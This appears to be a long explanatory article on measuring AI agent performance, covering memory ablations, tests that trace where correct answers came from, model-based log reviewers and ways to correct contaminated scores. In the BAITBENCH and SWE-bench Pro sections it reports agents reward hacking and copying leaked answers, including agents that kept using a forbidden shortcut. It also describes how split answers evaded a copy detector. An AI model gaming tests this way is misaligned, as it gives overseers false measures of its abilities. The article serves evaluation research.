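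One solution is to average over the possible orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. This gives 3 points to procedures and 6 to answers. The average is a fair way to divide the credit, but it is still a convention, and an evaluator who wants to know the effect of a specific change needs a different number. The full system would lose 5 points if the answers were deleted, and an agent that has only general notes would gain 7 if they were added.

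Detecting small steps also requires large samples. With 500 tasks, one attempt each and independent results, the difference between two neighbouring conditions has a standard error of about 3.2 points. The total gain of 15 points would be clear, but none of the four steps would be distinguishable from zero. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 5,000 attempts per condition. Using the same tasks in every condition helps, because differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out.

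Because early luck can change what an agent stores, the evaluator also needs several memories from separate learning runs.

### Equal token budgets

Keeping the memory text at the same length separates the effect of its contents from the effect of its length, which can do harm by itself. *VibeMemBench* examined 62 cases in which a long, cluttered record had lowered a model's result. Deleting lines that looked like misplaced instructions raised the average from 1.37 to 1.97 successes in four attempts, while deleting the same number of other lines at random raised it to 1.85. The amount of text seems to have caused more of the harm than the instructions did. Both increases may be too large, because the researchers selected cases that had gone badly, and some of those would have improved on a repeat anyway.

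Tests that limit memory text equally can still differ in how much they use a language model. Singh let each memory system add the same number of tokens to the prompt, but his own system also used a language model to organise its notes between sessions, while the exact record did not. In *PAST-Bench*, an extended version of Hermes used about 31,900 tokens per episode, compared with 12,600 for the original. The state effect was 0.15 for the extended version and 0.13 for the original, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

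To test whether memory is worth the tokens it uses, the evaluator can give the agent without memory the same total number of tokens for more steps or further attempts. This can be a demanding comparison. In the Terminal-Bench experiment by Yu and colleagues, extra attempts helped far more than notes did.

Comparing systems at equal memory length helps explain why a score changed, while comparing them at equal total spending shows which one a buyer should choose. Memory can also save tokens. In *VibeMemBench*, GLM-5 used about 21% fewer input tokens per attempt with the useful notes than without them, so forcing both conditions to use the same number of tokens would hide that saving.

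### Held-out templates

To measure what transfers to new kinds of task, an evaluator has to keep whole templates out of the learning phase. Dividing individual tasks at random is not enough. If each template has four tasks and a coin flip assigns each one to learning or testing, a test task has a

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

chance that at least one of the other three is in the learning set. Most of the test would then measure the reuse of procedures from the same template.

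The evaluator has to hold out whole sites to also exclude knowledge of a shared website or database. However, this stricter test would underestimate the benefit of memory for a company whose agent will work on one website.

### What each control costs

Most controls require another complete set of attempts, so an evaluator has to choose which explanations are worth testing.

| Control | What it separates | Extra cost |
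|---|---|---|
| State off | Retained state from the rest of the system | One more condition for each model |
| Placebo memory | Contents from the presence of text | One more condition, and text of the right length |
| Held-out templates | Transfer from reuse within a template | No extra condition, but fewer tasks for learning and testing |
| Unguessable tokens | Stored information from guessing and training data | New tasks, and a check that the token appears nowhere else |
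| Swap between two models | Writing notes from using them | Two more conditions |
| All combinations of four kinds of information | Individual effects from interactions | 16 conditions instead of the ladder's five |

Swaps become expensive quickly, because testing every combination of five writers and five users takes 25 conditions. The cost of a ladder depends mainly on the precision it needs. Ye and colleagues paid $25 per WebArena run with GPT-5-mini. At that rate, 5,000 attempts in each of five conditions would cost roughly $770, plus the cost of creating the memories. The same ladder would cost more than $15,000 with a model 20 times as expensive.

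If the budget allows only one extra condition, it should be a run with the state turned off, because no other control measures the total effect. If that effect is too small to distinguish from chance, more runs of the same two conditions would be more useful than dividing the effect into steps. If the effect is large, the next experiment should depend on the claim. A developer who says that an agent learned a general skill should test it on held-out templates, while one who says that a model writes better notes should swap notes between models.

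## How can an evaluator tell where a correct answer came from?

A matched persistence control shows how much memory changed an average score. Evaluators also have to judge individual successes after the test, often from a transcript alone. A transcript may show that an agent opened a page containing the answer, but this does not establish that the agent needed the page.

### Seeing an answer and using it

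An agent that sees an answer may not use it, because it has already solved the task or doesn't trust the source. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) showed wrong answers to three models. One of these, Llama 3.1 8B, still answered correctly in 234 attempts after retrieving the document with the wrong answer. In BAITBENCH's coin-flip task, agents often read the test labels, but Prasad and colleagues found that only about 16% of the submitted solutions exploited the public test.

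A transcript with no sign of copying doesn't prove that the agent worked out the answer itself, because an agent can use an answer it remembers from training, or a note already in its prompt, without taking any step a reviewer could spot.

### One question under three conditions

Luo and Peng's test, AcquaBench, changes the available answer and checks whether the agent's answer changes too. It uses HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each question appears in three conditions:

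- **CLEAN** contains only the documents that the benchmark normally provides.
- **GOLD** adds a sentence with the correct answer to one of those documents.
- **SHAM** adds the same sentence to the same document, but with a wrong answer of similar length and type.

The model, question, search method and scoring stay the same. In one example, the question asks who wrote the screenplay for Alain Resnais' second film. These were the answers from Llama 3.1 8B:

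| Condition | Answer in the added sentence | Agent's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAN | None | Alain Resnais, Chris Marker, and Ghislain Cloquet | Wrong |
| GOLD | Alain Robbe-Grillet | Alain Robbe-Grillet | Right |
| SHAM | Oldham County | Oldham County | Wrong |

The agent repeated whatever answer the sentence gave, evidently without checking it, since Oldham County is not a person. A reviewer who saw only the GOLD transcript could have concluded that the agent found a relevant document and read it correctly.

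Other patterns have different explanations:

| CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Repeats the wrong answer | The agent copied without an effective check |
| Wrong | Right | Gives a different wrong answer | The agent needed the correct answer but did not accept the false one |
| Right | Right | Right | The agent could solve the question without the added answer |
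| Right | Right | Repeats the wrong answer | The agent could solve the question but trusted the document more than its own work |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Something else helped, such as a different sequence of searches |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The agent did not find or use the answer, or the scorer rejected its wording |

The result on a single question cannot show where a correct answer came from, because an added sentence may also change what the agent searches for next. Luo and Peng therefore treat individual cases as illustrations and base their conclusions on averages.

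### What AcquaBench measured

The main experiment used 135 questions and three models. Each model attempted every question through four channels, which presented the retrieved text as search results, tool output, memory entries or reports from another agent, for a total of 540 attempts per model in each condition. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD minus CLEAN, in points | GOLD minus SHAM, in points |
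|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 (12.4 to 24.1) | 25.9 (19.6 to 32.4) |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 (11.9 to 22.4) | 23.9 (18.0 to 30.2) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 (6.7 to 16.5) | 19.1 (13.5 to 24.8) |

GOLD minus CLEAN measures how much the available answer inflated the score. GOLD minus SHAM shows that the answer's correctness mattered, not just the presence of another relevant sentence, but it overstates the inflation because the wrong answers lowered the SHAM score. For Llama, GOLD was 25.9 points above SHAM because GOLD was about 18 points above CLEAN and SHAM was about 8 points below it.

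The leak also obscured a difference between models. Qwen2.5 32B led the 14B version by 5.0 points in the CLEAN condition. In GOLD, it trailed by 0.6 points, a gap that could be due to chance.

All three models improved most when the text appeared as memory entries, scoring 17 to 21 points above CLEAN. But the four channels searched the same documents and differed only in labels and formatting, and Luo and Peng did not test whether the gains differed between channels by more than chance. The "memory" also contained nothing from earlier episodes, so the result is weak evidence about agents that write their own notes.

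The researchers planted an answer for every question, so these gains don't estimate how much scores are inflated on ordinary benchmarks. They also excluded 15 of the original 150 questions, mostly ones with long answers. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at rejecting a false answer.

In a smaller version with 38 questions, the added sentence gave the answer in another form, such as "Peachtree St." for "Peachtree Street". Qwen2.5 32B scored 10.5 points lower with the correct answer available than without it. The scorer still checked for the original wording, so an agent that copied the new form could be marked wrong. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that an agent ignored a leak.

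### Agents that check an answer first

An agent may test a supplied answer before accepting it, and testing an answer can be much easier than finding one. Suppose an agent has to find the two prime factors of 8,633 and cannot do so in the time allowed. If it finds a note with the factors 89 and 97, it can multiply them and confirm the answer. If the note gives 83 and 101, their product is not 8,633, and the agent has to give up.

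This agent fails in CLEAN, succeeds in GOLD and fails in SHAM, just as a blind copier does. The comparison correctly shows that the score depended on the leak, but it doesn't show that the agent checked the leaked answer. Recording the agent's wrong answers helps distinguish it from a blind copier, which would repeat 83 and 101.

A more capable agent might be able to factor the number itself and so succeed in all three conditions, but still use the note in GOLD to save work. The test would correctly find no inflation, but this would not show that the agent had worked out its GOLD answer independently. If the agent took far fewer steps in GOLD than in CLEAN, that would suggest it had used the note.

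### When no single document gives the answer away

Luo and Peng also tested whether a simple detector could find copied answers in transcripts. For each document the agent saw, the detector multiplied the share of the question's words that appeared in the document by the share of the agent's answer that appeared there. The highest product for any document was the attempt's suspicion score.

This worked well when one sentence contained the whole answer. A success that depended on the planted answer had a higher suspicion score than an honest success in about 93% to 97% of random pairs, depending on the model.

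The researchers then split each answer between two documents for 36 questions. For a question about who a film was dedicated to, one document stated that it was dedicated to a meaningless code, and the other that the code stood for Sam Phillips. Qwen2.5 32B combined the two and answered correctly, with a suspicion score of only 0.118.

Across these questions, success was still 11.8 points higher in GOLD than in SHAM for Llama and 14.6 points higher for Qwen2.5 32B. But the detector now ranked the copied answer as more suspicious in only 38% of pairs for Llama and 14% for Qwen, so it tended to rate honest answers as more suspicious than copied ones. The secret codes are artificial, but an agent could also assemble a real answer from several notes, and a search for a single page containing the answer would miss it.

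### How to review the logs

Most evaluators don't have three matched versions of every task, so they rely on log analysis. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the systematic study of an agent's inputs, actions and outputs. Language models usually do the first review because there are too many transcripts for people to read.

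The evaluator first has to define which behaviour counts as cheating, because the question "Did the agent cheat?" leaves too much to the reviewer's judgement. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the agency corrected a rule for CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. The old rule effectively barred agents from looking up any further information about a flaw. The new one lets them download the software's source code, as a human researcher would, but not look up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. Clearer rules of this kind also reduced false alarms from CAISI's reviewer models.

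Reviewers then need positive and negative examples. On a bug-fixing task, a positive example might be an agent that opens the later official fix and copies it, and a negative one might be an agent that reads old changes to understand the code. CAISI found that reviewer models worked best when given both kinds, and it wrote a separate list of examples for each benchmark.

Knowing the intended solution also helps. CAISI's reviewers often raised false alarms on hacking puzzles because designers hide the flags in many different ways. They became much more reliable when they could read the official solutions. In early versions, CAISI had some reviewers flag every successful solution that differed from the expected one. This can reveal an unintended shortcut, but it would miss an agent that copied the official fix. To catch copying, reviewers also have to look for solutions that are suspiciously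 similar to the official one, and for the moment when the agent could have seen it.

Finally, people have to check the results by hand. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends having the reviewer model cite the relevant passage, because model reviews sometimes include events that are not in the transcript. Ideally, the human checkers should not know the model's verdict. They should also read a sample of transcripts that the model did not flag, to find cases it missed.

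### How often reviewers are wrong

CAISI gives no error rates for its reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues do, although their reviewers were looking for faulty tasks, not cheating. They examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, where an agent handles customer requests, and concluded that 25 had errors or ambiguities. The table compares other reviews with theirs:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Agreed with Kirgis and colleagues | False alarms | Faulty tasks missed |
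|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 1 |
| Researchers at Amazon | 24 | 20 | 4 | 5 |

The models missed few faulty tasks but flagged many sound ones. The count of misses may understate how many they missed, because Kirgis and colleagues started their own review from automated flags. The "correct" labels are also uncertain, since the two human teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks.

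False alarms matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a copied answer and that a reviewer has the same error rates as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had on τ-bench. The reviewer would find 96% of the copied answers, or about 19, but would also flag 36% of the other 980 transcripts, or about 353. Only about one flag in 20 would be correct. An evaluator who marked every flagged success as a failure would distort the score more than the contamination did.

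Accuracy also depends on how obvious the behaviour is. Dubois and colleagues built a reviewer to detect agents refusing to do a task. Measured against human labels on 400 samples, it had an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, of 0.998 out of 1. Refusals are often explicit, so this is weak evidence that a reviewer could recognise an answer copied from memory.

Once the labels are reliable, Kirgis and colleagues recommend comparing successful attempts with failed ones. If agents looked for answers mainly in failed attempts, the behaviour cannot have inflated the score much. If they did so more often in successful attempts, it may have helped, but agents may also find answers more often on easy tasks. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against causal claims without an experiment.

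### Planting a shortcut on purpose

Evaluators can also plant a leak and count how often agents take it. Prasad and colleagues did this in BAITBENCH, whose three tasks involve predicting a value from a table of data. Besides the coin-flip task described earlier, there are two with a genuine pattern to learn as well as a shortcut:

- In the entity-overlap task, the same users or devices appear in the training and test data. Part of each value is specific to the user, so an agent can estimate it from that user's training rows but not predict it for a new user.
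- In the near-duplicate task, each test row has four almost identical training rows with exactly the same value.

An evaluator can use a second, hidden test in which the shortcut is unavailable. A solution that relies on the shortcut should do well on the public test and badly on the hidden one.

Seven agents each attempted 180 versions of these tasks. Two language models judged the submitted solutions, and on average they classified 57.1% of the attempts as reward hacking, meaning the agent raised its score without achieving what the task was meant to measure. The rates ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. On the two tasks with a genuine pattern, the median increase in prediction error on the hidden test was 1.005 for attempts judged as reward hacking and 0.012 for the others.

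The judges saw the hidden test's results, so those results do not independently confirm these judgements. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of attempts. In a human check that concentrated on difficult cases, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 clear cases.

Whether all of this was cheating is debatable. In half of the attempts, the instructions set the goal as the lowest error or highest accuracy and did not mention that the solution had to work for new users. Using a known user's past values is a sensible way to predict that user's next one. The other attempts are stronger evidence of cheating, because an added rule prohibited relying on overlap and duplicates, yet the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

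In 59% of the attempts that both judges considered reward hacking, the agent's text identified the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. A reviewer who searched the logs only for such statements would have missed the other 41%.

A planted shortcut may not represent natural ones. In BAITBENCH, the shortcut is always present, easy to find and very useful. On the entity-overlap task, the user-specific part accounts for about 40% of the variation in the values, as much as the genuine pattern. A real leak may be hard to find, incomplete or wrong. The average rate also depends on which tasks are included, since the rate was 82.5% for entity overlap, 72.5% for near-duplicates and 16.3% for coin flips.

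Prasad and colleagues call their result a lower bound on how often agents pursue such strategies when they are available, but their own preliminary tests give reasons to doubt this. They ran five agents on autoresearch, an open-source project in which agents try to improve the training of a small language model, and saw no cheating. They also found no clear cases when they put the agents under pressure and set impossible targets. These tests were few and offered different opportunities to cheat, but they show that a rate measured on planted shortcuts does not automatically apply elsewhere.

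### Mark it wrong, remove it or run it again

When an evaluator has confirmed that a success was contaminated, the score needs correcting. Suppose that an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds on 60, and that five of the successes are contaminated. There are three ways to correct the score:

| Treatment | Corrected score | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the five as wrong | 55/100 = 55% | The share of tasks the agent solved without the leak |
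| Remove the five tasks | 55/95 = 57.9% | The success rate on the remaining tasks |
| Close the leak and rerun the five | Between 55% and 60% | The success rate on all 100 tasks without the leak |

Marking the successes wrong makes sense when the evaluation also tests whether the agent follows the rules. The resulting score is a minimum estimate of ability, because the agent might have solved some of the five tasks without help. CAISI suggests failing the affected attempts automatically when rule-breaking is common and discarding them when it is rare.

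Removing the five tasks is equivalent to assuming that the agent would have solved them at the same 57.9% rate as the rest. The evaluator also has to remove any tasks that the agent failed after seeing leaked answers. If there were five of these, the score would become 55/90, or 61.1%, which is higher than the original. When comparing models, the evaluator should remove the same tasks for every model so that they are all scored on the same test.

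Rerunning the five tasks with the leak closed best shows what the agent could have done without it. If the agent solves three of them, the corrected score is 58%. Rerunning also limits the harm from false alarms, since an agent that solved a task honestly will often solve it again. The score is certain to fall between 55% and 60% only if the evaluator keeps the other 95 results. Repeating all 100 tasks could give a score outside that range, through chance or because closing the leak also blocked something useful.

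Whether an evaluator marks copied answers wrong or excludes them matters far more when there is more contamination. In Jain's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, 63% of the successes were copied. Marking them wrong would lower the score from 87.1% to about 32%, while excluding them would lower it to about 71%. The model scored 73.0% when run with the leaks closed.

In that case, removing the copied tasks gave nearly the same score as the rerun because they were apparently about as hard for the model as the others. Removed tasks can also be much harder than the rest. When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty τ-bench tasks, the average share of tasks that agents could solve five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the removed tasks must have averaged only 1.6%. Removing them was justified because they were faulty, but the new score is for a very different set of tasks.

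AcquaBench allows a comparison between corrected scores and scores from a clean test. Luo and Peng took the GOLD scores and marked a success as wrong if the agent had seen the planted answer and had failed the same question in CLEAN. The corrected scores were 50.2%, 66.3% and 70.7%, compared with 53.0%, 67.0% and 72.0% in CLEAN. They were slightly too low because the agent failed some questions in GOLD that it answered correctly in CLEAN, and the correction only removes successes. Without the CLEAN results, an evaluator could not have known which successes depended on the planted answer, and rejecting every success in which the agent had seen that answer would have lowered the scores further.
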